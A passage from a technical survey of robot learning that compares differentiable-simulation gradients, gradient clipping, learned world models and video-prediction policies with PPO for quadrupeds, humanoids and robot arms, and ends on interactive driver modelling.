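Policies trained this way trotted and paced on the real robot without further training. The robot recovered from a sideways push in 14 trials. It also walked over scattered debris and a surface coated with boric acid. The coated surface had a friction coefficient of about 0.25, and training had used no coefficient below 0.4.

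In simulation, Kim and colleagues compared the exact gradient, a gradient with only the Signorini condition relaxed, and their own fully relaxed gradient. For trotting and pacing, the objective specified when the robot should lift each foot. The robot learned these gaits with either relaxed gradient, but with the exact gradient it learned them only partially and fell more often. The other tasks specified only a forward speed and left the gait open. The robot learned them only with the fully relaxed gradient. With the other two, its feet stayed in place while its body moved ahead, and it pitched forward and fell in nearly every rollout.

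This happens because a sticking foot has a velocity derivative of zero, so the gradient doesn't capture how a change in the leg's torque could make the foot step or slide. Kim and colleagues also trained on slippery ground, where feet often slid by accident. The exact gradient still failed, so encountering the right contact mode during training was not enough. With the relaxed gradient, a policy trained on slippery ground for 160,000 steps, which took 172 seconds, walked on the real robot without a prescribed gait.

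Kim and colleagues then trained the trot with PPO, using the same simulator, observations and cost.

| Result | Simulated robots | Simulated steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffContact learns to trot | 1 | 100,000 | 1.8 min |
| DiffContact tracks speed about as well as PPO | 4 | about 400,000 | 2.3 min |
| DiffContact matches PPO's overall cost | 16 | about 1.6 million | 4.3 min |
| PPO learns to trot | 128 | about 10 million | 17.7 min |

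DiffContact needs about a hundredth of PPO's samples to learn any trot, but about a sixth to learn one that is as good overall as PPO's. With larger batches, both methods had speed errors of roughly 0.10 metres per second.

The time saved depends on the hardware. Backward passes take a lot of computation, and DiffContact with 64 robots took 17.2 minutes on the ten-core processor, nearly as long as PPO with 128. PPO would run much better on a graphics processor. Rudin and colleagues used PPO on one to train a robot to walk on stairs in about the same time, whereas Kim and colleagues' robot walked on flat ground with feet modelled as points. Kim and colleagues still have to extend their method to uneven terrain and other foot shapes.

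### ∇PO: keeping one bad sample from spoiling the batch

*∇PO* (November 2026) uses a harder task and a faster simulator. A single policy must make the G1 copy 40 recordings of people, which total 2.45 hours of motion. The simulator, NablaEngine, follows MuJoCo's contact equations and computes exact derivatives on a graphics processor. Each update uses 2,048 windows of 64 steps, which gives 131,072 action gradients.

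Nearly all of these gradients have a reasonable size. Now and then, a single one is a billion times larger than the rest, typically because two surfaces barely touch. Training programs usually prevent explosions by shrinking the whole batch until its total size is below a limit. If one sample accounts for almost all of the total, this shrinks the other 131,071 to practically nothing. ∇PO instead shrinks each sample separately:

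$$\tilde g_i = g_i \min\left(1,\ \frac{3\,\mathrm{median}_j \|g_j\|}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

No sample can then be more than three times the size of the median sample. The limit changes with the batch, so it doesn't need to be retuned when a task has unusually large or small gradients.

The second change makes better use of each batch, since simulating and differentiating a window costs far more than updating the network. ∇PO turns the gradients into targets for the policy:

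$$y_t = a_t + \frac{\delta}{G}\, \tilde g_t$$

Here $G$ is the root mean square of the clipped gradients over the batch. Each target is the action the robot took, moved a little in the direction that would have raised the return. The policy then learns to output the targets by supervised learning, taking eight steps to reduce the total squared error $\sum_t \|y_t - \mu_\theta(s_t)\|^2$ between the targets and its intended actions. The typical move $\delta$ starts at 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, per joint. Together with the clipping, this limits the average move of the joints in any one sample to about 7 degrees. Repeated steps on the same batch are fairly safe because the policy approaches the targets and stops there. PPO's clipped objective has a similar purpose.

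Without the clipping, training collapsed within about 100 updates, and the robot fell in almost every recording. With one regression step instead of eight, the robot still learned but took about 50% longer to reach a good score.

The score is the tracking reward over each full recording, minus small penalties, as a fraction of the maximum. A robot that falls early earns no reward for the rest of the recording.

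| Method | Runs | Time to reach 0.721 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇PO | 5 | 1.5 min | 0.929 |
| SHAC, shrinking the whole batch | 3 | 27 min | 0.817 |
| PPO for 6 hours | 1 | 5.0 hours | 0.721 |
| PPO for 48 hours on a slower processor | 3 | 4.4 hours | 0.782 |

The 48-hour runs correspond to between 13.6 and 16.8 hours on the processor used for the other runs, and their times to reach 0.721 are converted in the same way. Calculated from the paper's settings, ∇PO reached 0.721 after about 50 million simulated steps, and the 6-hour PPO run reached it after about 14 billion. Those steps represent 12 days and nearly nine years of robot time, respectively.

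The factor of 200 between 1.5 minutes and 5 hours is based on a single PPO run, though the three longer runs took nearly as long to reach the same score. Part of the advantage comes from NablaEngine. Using the public simulator MuJoCo Warp instead slows PPO by a factor of 2.9 and ∇PO by about 4.7, which would reduce the advantage to roughly 120. The PPO settings also came from BeyondMimic, which trained a separate policy for each recording. Better settings or more processors might help PPO, but it would need a very large improvement to close the gap. Even SHAC, with its crude clipping, ended with a higher score than PPO here.

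Two policies trained with earlier versions of ∇PO, one in less than ten minutes, controlled a real G1. Each completed seven trials of walking, dancing and fighting moves without falling, with a slack safety strap overhead. In simulation, training the G1 with ∇PO took 3 minutes for following speed commands, 10 for lifting a two-kilogram box and about 20 for crossing ten kinds of terrain.

### Where PPO still wins

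*∇PO* also compares the two methods on 16 standard simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop or swinging a pendulum upright. ∇PO reached 80% of the best known score sooner than PPO on 14 of them. PPO was faster on the other two, the hopper and the two-legged walker from the Brax benchmark. On the hopper, ∇PO never reached 80% and finished with 2,716 against PPO's 3,589. On the walker, ∇PO caught up and finished slightly higher. PPO also finished slightly higher, 978 to 974, on a task in which an arm reaches for a small target.

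∇PO got these scores with different settings for each task. With the same settings on every task, it still scored higher than PPO on 10 of the 16, but its score on Brax's four-legged "ant" dropped from 7,019 to 650, compared with 4,174 for PPO. PPO's settings were tuned for each task in both comparisons.

Sparse rewards are a more basic problem. If a rollout earns no reward, small changes to it usually earn none either, so all the derivatives are zero until the critic has learned something useful. On a task that gives points only when a pole on a cart is nearly upright, ∇PO with its fixed setting scored 0. Mixing in zeroth-order gradients raised the score to 292, and longer windows and more noise raised it to 675. PPO also scored 0. Soft actor-critic averaged 539, but its results varied widely between runs.

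The exact gradient can also vanish before contact, because moving a hand slightly does nothing to a box it isn't touching. NablaEngine can add a push, only in the backward pass, that grows as the hand approaches the box. In a box-pushing task, this reduced the average position error from 4.6 to 3.8 centimetres.

### Bias, variance or outliers?

Suh and colleagues (2022) emphasise that where the dynamics jump, first-order gradient samples can agree closely with one another and still be biased. Onoda and colleagues (April 2026) tested how much this bias matters in practice.

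They first built a better detector of jumps, called DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient). It compares how much the returns vary with how much their slopes vary. Let $f$ be the return, $\sigma$ the noise, $v$ the variance of the first-order samples and $\bar g$ their average. DDCG mixes the two gradients by variance if

$$v + \epsilon_v \ge 2(1 - c)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2} - 2\|\bar g\|^2$$

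and otherwise uses only the zeroth-order one. The term $\epsilon_v$ allows for error in the measured variance, and $c = 0.3$ allows for functions that are not exactly quadratic.

In the landing example, ignoring $\epsilon_v$, the reward with a jump gives 0 on the left side of the test and 0.19 on the right. The rewards vary but the slopes don't, so the slopes miss the change in reward, and DDCG rejects them. The smooth reward gives 4 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so DDCG accepts its slopes.

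On Suh and colleagues' tasks, including the ball and wall, friction and tennis, the bias did appear. First-order gradients and plain variance weighting got stuck, while DDCG and the alpha-order method kept improving. DDCG used the same setting for every task. But variance weighting worked well when one block pushed another through a stiff spring, a task where Onoda and colleagues had expected bias.

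They then turned to three standard tasks: a pole on a cart, the hopper and the ant. For the last two they made contact 50 and 10 times stiffer than usual, to give bias every chance to appear. The alpha-order method did no better than plain variance weighting, even after tuning. The best results on the hopper and the ant came from IVW-H, which calculates a separate weight for each time step and each action dimension:

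$$\alpha_{t,a} = \frac{v_{0,t,a}}{v_{0,t,a} + v_{1,t,a}}$$

A hard landing disturbs the derivatives for the actions before it, and separate weights let the method give less weight to those derivatives while still using the precise gradients for later actions. IVW-H has no jump detector. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance is the main practical obstacle on these tasks.

*∇PO* traces this to rare extreme samples. SHAC's published code halts when gradients explode, which happened within about five minutes on the humanoid. In the update that stopped one run, one gradient sample was 2.2 billion times the median, although the 99.9th percentile had stayed flat throughout training. The paper concludes that exact contact gradients are "heavy-tailed, not biased".

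There is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion but less for the second. The paper shows that NablaEngine's derivatives match the exact derivatives of the simulated physics. That doesn't rule out the bias that Suh and colleagues describe, which arises even when every derivative is exact, as it did with the landing drone. The better evidence against serious bias is that ∇PO learns so well once it has clipped the outliers.

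Clipping can even bias the gradient. In the landing example with the centimetre-wide ramp, suppose that aiming further forward also uses fuel, which lowers the reward by 0.01 points per metre. About 412 landings in 413 then have a derivative of −0.01, and the remaining one has a derivative of nearly 100. The true average is about 0.23, so the drone should aim further forward. Limiting each sample to three times the median size cuts the large derivative to 0.03. The average becomes about −0.01, and the drone backs away from the platform. The outlier here was the only sample that included the gain from reaching the platform, whereas the outliers on the humanoid were mostly noise.

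The choice of simulator probably explains much of the disagreement. Suh and colleagues picked tasks where the outcome jumps, because a ball either clears a wall or hits it. Onoda and colleagues' robots stood on penalty springs, which are continuous however stiff they are, so their derivatives are right on average, though noisy. ∇PO used MuJoCo's soft contact and a robot made of rounded shapes, with no sharp corners to catch on. It also removed by hand the large jump that occurs when a fall abruptly ends the reward. The method ignores the derivative of the fall itself and adds a penalty that grows smoothly as the robot tips or sinks.

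Kim and colleagues' failures with exact derivatives are also consistent with this explanation. They used hard contact and a policy without random noise, so the gradient was zero when a foot stuck. In MuJoCo, a loaded foot always creeps slightly, and ∇PO adds noise to its actions, so some gradient remains.

The task also matters. A recording shows the humanoid when to lift each foot. The prescribed gait did much the same for the trot, where the exact gradient partly worked. Two box tasks in *∇PO* show the effect within one simulator. Smoothing the contact in the training objective raised the G1's success rate at pushing a box from 68% to 89%. When the G1 lifted a box by copying a recording of a person lifting one, it succeeded 99% of the time with or without smoothing.

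## Does a learned dynamics model work better?

A robot usually needs fewer trials with a learned model than with PPO, but learned models do not reliably beat the best model-free methods. On standard simulated benchmarks, recent model-free algorithms that reuse old data match or beat agents that plan or practise inside a learned model. Learned models have worked better as a source of gradients for training humanoids, and they let robots learn from video that has no recorded actions.

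### Why a model can save samples

Recht's count of equations suggests that a model can learn much more from each step than a value function can. On the Unitree G1 humanoid in *SuperMimic*, the sensors alone supply 64 new numbers per step that a model can learn to predict: the position and velocity of 29 joints, the body's rotation speed and the direction of gravity. A critic receives the next state too, but uses it only to calculate a single target. The reduction in data needed is less than 64-fold, because neighbouring joints move together, which makes many of the numbers partly redundant.

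A model can also keep learning from old data. How a leg responds to a torque doesn't depend on which policy chose the torque, so early recordings remain correct. DDPG and soft actor-critic reuse old data too, but they have to recalculate the critic's targets as the policy changes.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that a gap exists even without contact. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost:

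$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t$$

The state has $n$ components, the action has $d$, and $w_t$ is normally distributed noise. Tu and Recht chose a family of problems in which the cost is the squared size of the state and the best action cancels the state's predictable motion. The model-based method applies random actions for $N$ rollouts of $T$ steps, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and computes a controller from the fit. The model-free method is REINFORCE with a linear policy.

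| Method | Excess cost after $N$ rollouts, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Learned model | at most $nd/N$ |
| Policy gradient with effectively no baseline | at least $T^2 d n^3/N$ |
| Policy gradient with the exact value function as baseline | at least $T d n^2/N$ |
| Policy gradient with exact advantages | at least $d^2 n/N$ |

With ten state components, four action components and 20 steps, policy gradient therefore needs about 40,000, 200 or 4 times as many rollouts, depending on the baseline. The two smaller factors favor policy gradient, because in practice the learner would have to estimate the value function or the advantages. Tu and Recht also proved that no algorithm exploring with noisy linear policies can beat $nd/N$ by more than a constant factor on these problems.

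The theorems describe what happens as the number of rollouts becomes very large, and they assume that the fitted model has exactly the right form. If the true dynamics include a contact that the model can't represent, more data won't remove the resulting error. Theoretical results for other problems are also mixed. For problems with a finite list of states and actions, Tu and Recht found that the best known guarantees for model-based and model-free methods differed only in how they depended on the horizon, and Zhang, Zhou and Ji closed that gap with a model-free algorithm in 2020. But Tu and Recht also cite a specially constructed family of problems in which every model-free algorithm needs exponentially more samples as the horizon grows, while a model-based one does not.

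### Planning and practising inside a model

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses MPC with five neural networks trained on different samples of the same data. The planner draws random action sequences, averages the returns that the networks predict for each, keeps the best sequences and draws new ones near them, repeating this for a few rounds. If one network wrongly predicts a return of 100 for a plan and the other four correctly predict 0, the average is only 20, so the planner is less likely to choose that plan. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, Chua and colleagues reported that PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic and 125 times fewer than PPO.

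MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses its model only during training. It starts imagined rollouts from states the robot visited, continues them for a few steps, often just one, and trains soft actor-critic on the results. On the simulated ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2021 Chen and colleagues matched MBPO's sample efficiency with a model-free method, REDQ. It trains a larger group of critics and updates them 20 times for each time step. Much of the earlier saving in data can therefore come from making more updates on the same data, without a model.

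In the Dreamer family of algorithms, which Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, an encoder compresses camera images or sensor readings into a short vector called a *latent state*. The model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and an actor and a critic learn from the rollouts it generates. The original Dreamer trained the actor by backpropagating through the model, whereas DreamerV3 (2023) uses a zeroth-order policy gradient.

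*DayDreamer* (2022) ran the method on real robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. *A Walk in the Park* trained a similar robot to walk in 20 minutes without a model. These times don't settle which method is faster, because DayDreamer's robot also had to learn to get up by itself.

Dreamer 4 (2025) moved to learning from recordings alone. It learned a world model from videos of people playing the computer game Minecraft, then practised inside that model without playing the game itself. It then collected diamonds in the game, which takes a long chain of mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The model needed recorded actions for only a small share of the videos to learn what the actions do. This supports Chaubard and Gupta's argument about cheap video, at least in a game.

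TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) plans at run time in a latent model. It predicts only three steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. A learned policy generates some of the candidate plans, which reduces the search.

### Comparisons with recent model-free methods

*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin et al., 2026) compares these methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks, each scored out of 1,000. The seven hardest tasks involve a dog with 38 action dimensions and a humanoid with 24. The scores below are averages after 500,000 decisions.

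| Method | Use of prediction | 21 easier tasks | 7 dog and humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 327 | 33 |
| DreamerV3 | Trains a policy in imagined rollouts | 704 | 8 |
| TD-MPC2 | Plans with a model at run time | 889 | 465 |
| SimbaV2 | None | 874 | 729 |
| MR.Q | Learns features by predicting | 874 | 723 |
| DR.Q | Learns features by predicting | 886 | 842 |

The averages for PPO and DreamerV3 are calculated from the individual scores in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q. On the easier tasks, TD-MPC2 scores about the same as the three model-free methods at the bottom of the table. On the harder tasks it scores well below them, though it beat MR.Q and SimbaV2 at making the humanoid walk. PPO does very badly on both, so comparing a method only with PPO makes almost any sample-efficient method look good.

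SimbaV2 gets its results from a better network design. It keeps the sizes of weights and internal features under control, which makes the critic's training more stable. MR.Q is closer to the boundary between the two families. It turns a state and action into a feature vector $z_{sa}$, then trains those features to predict the reward $r$ and the features $z_{s'}$ of the next state:

$$\left(z_{sa}^{\top} w_r - r\right)^2 + \lambda\left(z_{sa}^{\top} W_p - z_{s'}\right)^2$$

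This is a simplified version of the training objective, where $w_r$ and $W_p$ are learned weights. The actor and critic use the features, but MR.Q never plans or trains on imagined rollouts, as *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Still, in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, removing the prediction objective lowered the average score across all 28 tasks by about 190 points, from 835.

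Lyu and colleagues' method, DR.Q, makes the prediction task harder by also requiring the network to pick out the correct next state from the others in the training batch. This discourages features that are close in value but carry little information. DR.Q also trains more often on transitions that are both recent and surprising.

The comparison has weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues took many of the scores from earlier papers, and the TD-MPC2 results come from runs with default settings rather than settings tuned for each task. The ranking also depends on the kind of task. MR.Q leads when the input is camera images, with 602 points against 492 for TD-MPC2 and 463 for DreamerV3, but DreamerV3 beats MR.Q on Atari games, though it has 40 times as many parameters. All of these tasks are simulated. Even so, the results contradict the idea that an agent must use a model to simulate the consequences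 of its actions to learn complex movement efficiently.

### Growing errors and tempting errors

A model that is accurate over one step can be useless over fifty, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds an error of $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $g$. After $k$ steps the error is

$$e_k = \epsilon\,\frac{g^k - 1}{g - 1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $g = 1.1$, the error is about 0.06 after 5 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. If $g$ is 0.9 instead, the error never exceeds 0.1. A body that settles back towards its planned motion is therefore much easier to predict than one that is about to fall.

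Short rollouts, as in MBPO and TD-MPC2, limit how far prediction errors accumulate. Training the model on its own predictions also helps. *SuperMimic* starts from a recorded state, predicts eight steps in a row and compares all of them with the recording, so the network learns to correct its errors. Its model stays stable over rollouts of any length, although its predictions may still be inaccurate.

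Optimisation amplifies a model's errors because it favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, all with a true return of 0. If the model's predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best has a predicted return of about 3.2. With a million plans this rises to about 4.9, so searching more plans widens the gap between predicted and true return. The learned models with negative mass that Deisenroth and colleagues described are an extreme case of the same problem.

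Trying the plan on the robot reveals the mistake and adds a correct example to the data, so most successful systems alternate between collecting data, fitting the model and improving the policy. Correcting mistakes this way is easy in a simulator, but on hardware a bad plan may break a gearbox.

### Can a network learn contact?

Contact is hard to learn because it occupies few moments in the training data, even though much depends on them. Suppose a network learns from recordings of a foot that moves down at one metre per second from random heights of up to a metre and stops when it lands. With 20 milliseconds between recordings, the foot travels 2 centimetres per step, so only 2% of the steps include a landing. A network that always predicted that the foot would keep moving would have an average velocity error of only 0.02 metres per second.

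In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021), Parmar, Halm and Posa trained networks on simulated contact and varied only its stiffness. When contact was stiffer, the networks were harder to train, generalised less well and needed more data, even for a simple system. The researchers warned that results from soft simulators might not carry over to rigid hardware.

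One solution is to build contact into the model. A *linear complementarity system* has linear dynamics plus a vector of contact-like forces $\lambda_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + C\lambda_t + c_1, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \perp D s_t + E a_t + F\lambda_t + c_2 \ge 0$$

The learner fits the matrices and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The condition on the right is a general form of the Signorini condition, so each force switches on or off as the state changes. Three such forces can divide the dynamics into up to eight linear pieces with sharp borders. With only one force, this kind of model can exactly represent the kink in the earlier example of a one-kilogram object meeting the ground. In 2022, Jin and colleagues developed a way to learn these systems from data.

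Building in more physics can further reduce the data needed. ContactNets (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learned the geometry and friction of a tossed cube and predicted realistic impacts using one minute of real data. But every prediction requires solving for the contact forces, and somebody has to decide how many there could be.

*DynaMimic* (2026) uses a compromise for humanoids. Its network first predicts contact forces and torques, along with residual forces for other effects, then uses them to predict the next state. An ordinary network would have to capture these effects implicitly. Training differentiates through the predictions to improve the policy, so the model needs good derivatives as well as accurate states.

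Ordinary networks have nevertheless trained humanoids successfully in MuJoCo, where contact is soft and thousands of simulated robots supply data. However, *SuperMimic* leaves out BeyondMimic's random pushes, because its deterministic model couldn't predict the sudden changes in velocity they cause.

### When a less accurate model trains a better policy

If the policy learns from the model's derivatives, other things matter besides the model's accuracy. Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PWM* with a version of the ball-and-wall problem in which the ball sticks to the wall. They trained two small networks to predict the distance thrown, then used gradient descent to choose the angle.

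| Function used for gradient descent | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The smoother network was the least accurate model but gave by far the best throw. Some of its layers convert groups of internal values into positive numbers that add up to one, which limits how sharply its output can change. This blurs the jump at the top of the wall into a slope that gradient descent can follow over the wall.

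On a double pendulum, learned models also gave more useful gradients than the true dynamics. A model trained on 16-step predictions stayed useful over longer rollouts than one trained on three-step predictions.

Georgiev and colleagues trained policies for five simulated bodies using pretrained world models. Their method earned higher rewards than SHAC, which used the simulator's own derivatives. It also beat TD-MPC2, which used the same world model but planned at run time. TD-MPC2 did not scale well to the largest body, a humanoid with 152 action dimensions. On a set of 80 tasks, their method earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2 and trained each policy in under ten minutes, not counting the time to train the world model.

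A later experiment in *∇PO* suggests that SHAC understates how well exact gradients can work. The paper replaced the simulator in ∇PO's training windows with a learned model and kept the policy, critic and data collection the same. After 4,000 updates on the 40 human recordings, the run with exact gradients scored 0.883 and the run with the learned model scored 0.869. Both runs clipped extreme samples. With a shorter window and without that clipping, the learned model reached only 0.828.

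The quality of the model still made a big difference. For each sample, *∇PO* measured the cosine similarity between the learned and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The median reached 0.94 for the best model but stayed below 0.5 for a weaker one, whose gradients pointed in an opposing direction in 13% to 30% of samples.

These findings are compatible because they involve different problems. Blurring helps when the outcome jumps, as it does at the top of a wall. In MuJoCo's soft contact, the main problem is a few enormous gradient samples, and clipping them lets the exact derivatives work slightly better than a good approximation.

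### World models for humanoids

SuperMimic showed that this approach works at scale. In each training iteration, the current policy controls simulated robots to collect transitions, and a network learns to predict them. The policy then improves by backpropagation through 32 steps predicted by the network, with a critic estimating later rewards, as in SHAC.

*SuperMimic* compares its method with PPO on the 40 recordings, using the same observations, rewards and network sizes. SuperMimic reached a score of 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU. After 18 hours, PPO had reached 0.60 on one GPU, 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight.

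On a much larger set of 129,514 motions, SuperMimic failed on 25 after three hours of training on one GPU, and on none after 9.8 hours on two GPUs. The released SONIC policy, which took about 21,000 GPU-hours to train, failed on 179. SONIC was trained on different hardware and on 2.3 times as much motion data, but these differences are far too small to explain why it took roughly 7,000 times as many GPU-hours as SuperMimic's three-hour run.

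The model did not become less accurate as the library of motions grew from 1 hour to 264 hours. Every recording uses the same body, so more motions give the model more examples of the same physics. A real G1 robot running the trained policy performed a skipping jump, a roll on the floor and two kinds of flip, although the paper gives no success rate.

Training is fast partly because the world model runs more than ten times faster than MuJoCo Warp at the usual batch sizes. The model's derivatives contribute even more to the speed. On walking and running motions, SuperMimic needed about 64 times fewer imagined steps to match the best result of PPO trained inside the same kind of world model.

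*∇Mimic* (2026), which presents the same motion tracker as ∇PO, concludes that SuperMimic is evidence for using derivatives, not for using world models. The comparison with PPO inside the world model largely supports this. But most simulators don't provide derivatives, and a learned model can supply them. In principle, it could do the same for a real robot. SuperMimic learned only from a simulator on flat ground, so its world model is a fast, differentiable copy of physics that engineers had already written down. SuperMimic therefore doesn't show that a humanoid can learn from less real-world experience.

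#### How much of the gradient is real?

A model can predict states well and still have wrong derivatives. Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, checked for this in a tracker trained by SuperMimic's method. They started from thousands of recorded states, used the model's derivatives to choose changes to the next 64 actions, and tried those changes in the simulator.

| Size of the gradient compared with the batch median | Share of the predicted change that appeared |
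|---|---|
| Below the median | 96% |
| 1 to 3 times | 84% |
| 3 to 10 times | 45% |
| 10 to 30 times | 8% |
| More than 30 times | 1% |

Small gradients were almost entirely correct, while the largest were almost useless. About one rollout in 200 had a gradient over 30 times the median, but those rollouts made up 22% of the total gradient size. Gradients of the same size were about equally reliable for easy and difficult motions.

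For gradients in the middle of the range, changing the actions produced most of the predicted gain in the model but less than half of it in the simulator, so the model was smooth there but wrong about the physics. For the largest gradients, changing the actions didn't produce the predicted gain even in the model, because the slope held over such a small region that a slight change moved past it.

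Dang and Edelkamp therefore limit each rollout's gradient to ten times the median. In their test, this removed 15% of the total gradient size but only about 1% of the part that a second rollout from the same state reproduced. This is direct evidence that the outliers were mostly noise, unlike the rare but important samples in the drone and ramp example.

They also start more simulated episodes from moments where the model and critic predict low returns. With both changes and a minor adjustment to where imagined rollouts begin, the average score on 353 motions the policy had never seen rose from 0.948 to 0.960. The robot persistently fell in 3 to 7 of 11,828 clips, down from 14 to 19.

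#### From hours to minutes

In 2026, Huy-Quang Dao released InstantTrack, a modified version of SuperMimic. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) reports that InstantTrack uses a different optimiser, Muon, has the policy output corrections to the recorded pose, and deploys an average of the policy's recent weights. When *∇PO* tested both programs on the same GPU, InstantTrack levelled off at 0.890 and SuperMimic's public code at 0.838.

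Chen sped up training again by restarting episodes near the deployed policy's failures, making later updates smaller and cutting the overhead of each iteration. BlinkMimic learned all 40 recordings in 3.4 minutes on one consumer GPU. "Learned" here means scoring at least 0.82 with no failed recording at three checkpoints in a row. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) builds on BlinkMimic's code and reports learning motion tracking and walking in under a minute.

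With exact gradients, ∇PO passed 0.82 in 2.5 minutes on a more powerful GPU and without having to meet the failure condition. Learned and exact derivatives are therefore about equally fast for this task, and both are much faster than PPO.

### Robots that predict video

The humanoid models receive exact states from a simulator. A robot arm in a kitchen has only its joint sensors and cameras, so its model has to predict images or some compressed form of them. The model can learn much of this from ordinary video.

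V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, began with a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a model to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_k} \left\| \hat z(a_1,\dots,a_k) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|_1$$

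Here $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state after the actions and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the latent form of the picture. The arm worked in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a cloned policy that doesn't predict the future, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

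But V-JEPA 2-AC was slow, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action, and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. A planner that used NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator took about four minutes per action and failed to complete the same pick-and-place tasks.

DreamZero, published by NVIDIA researchers in 2026, avoids the search by generating video and actions together. It is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, further trained on robot recordings, with about 500 hours for one two-armed robot. Given an instruction and recent camera images, it generates a short video of what should happen next and the movements that would make it happen. After the robot moves, real images replace the predicted ones in its memory, which stops prediction errors from accumulating.

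DreamZero runs seven times a second and scored more than twice as high as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots doing the tasks, without recorded actions, improved its results on unfamiliar tasks by over 42%. This is the most direct support so far for Chaubard and Gupta's claim that robots can learn from video.

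The advantage may be smaller on familiar tasks. Cosmos Policy, another NVIDIA system from 2026, predicts actions, future images and the value of the resulting state. It succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with about 97% for OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier cloned policy without video prediction. When Cosmos Policy also used its predictions to choose among several actions, it did better on difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot.

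DreamZero learns from recordings of successful behaviour, so it is closer to behaviour cloning with an added prediction task than to reinforcement learning. The policies it beat were also trained mainly by cloning. HIL-SERL, which learns by trial and error with human corrections, did much better than cloning, but nobody has yet compared it with DreamZero on the same tasks with the same amount of robot time.

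## Why are other drivers hard to model?

Other drivers are hard to model mainly because they react to what the self-driving car does, and recordings contain few examples of how they respond to its unusual manoeuvres. Their randomness and the lack of derivatives are smaller problems. A planner needs predictions that change with its own plan, and a policy that learns by trial and error needs to train in traffic that reacts realistically.

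### Merging into a gap that isn't there yet

In the Y Combinator talk, Chaubard gives an example from work on self-driving cars, in which a car enters a busy roundabout. The car pushes into the traffic, and the other drivers adapt. A planner that predicted they would not react would also predict a crash on every path into the roundabout, so the car would never move.

The same problem arises in a lane change. Suppose traffic in the next lane moves at 15 metres per second, with 12 metres between one car and the next. The merging car is 4.5 metres long and, with 5 metres of clear road at each end, needs a 14.5-metre gap. A planner that assumes constant speeds predicts that every gap will stay at 12 metres, so it never merges.

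If the car edges towards the line, the driver behind the gap may brake at 1 metre per second squared for three seconds. This puts that driver further back by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1\times 3^2 = 4.5 \text{ metres}$$

and the gap grows to 16.5 metres, which is enough. A driver who instead accelerates at the same rate shrinks it to 7.5 metres. Newton's laws describe both outcomes equally well. They don't tell the planner which one the driver will choose, or how edging over affects that choice.

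Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the same failure among pedestrians as the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner judges every path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that the robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, not only when uncertainty spreads each person's predicted positions until they fill the room. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder and the planner treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through, even though real people would make room.

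Trautman's remedy is to predict all the paths together, including the robot's own. Let $f^R$ be the robot's path, $f^i$ the path of person $i$, and $z$ the observations so far. The joint prediction is

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \propto \psi \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i)$$

where the product includes the robot. The factor $\psi$ shrinks when any two paths come close at the same moment, so combinations that collide are improbable. In the most probable combination, the robot and the people often each give way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then predicts again.

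In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared planners that modelled cooperation between people and the robot with one that ignored it, in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. The planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved. A wrong guess about cooperation does much less harm at walking speed than on a motorway.

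### Unknown, random, adaptive and non-differentiable

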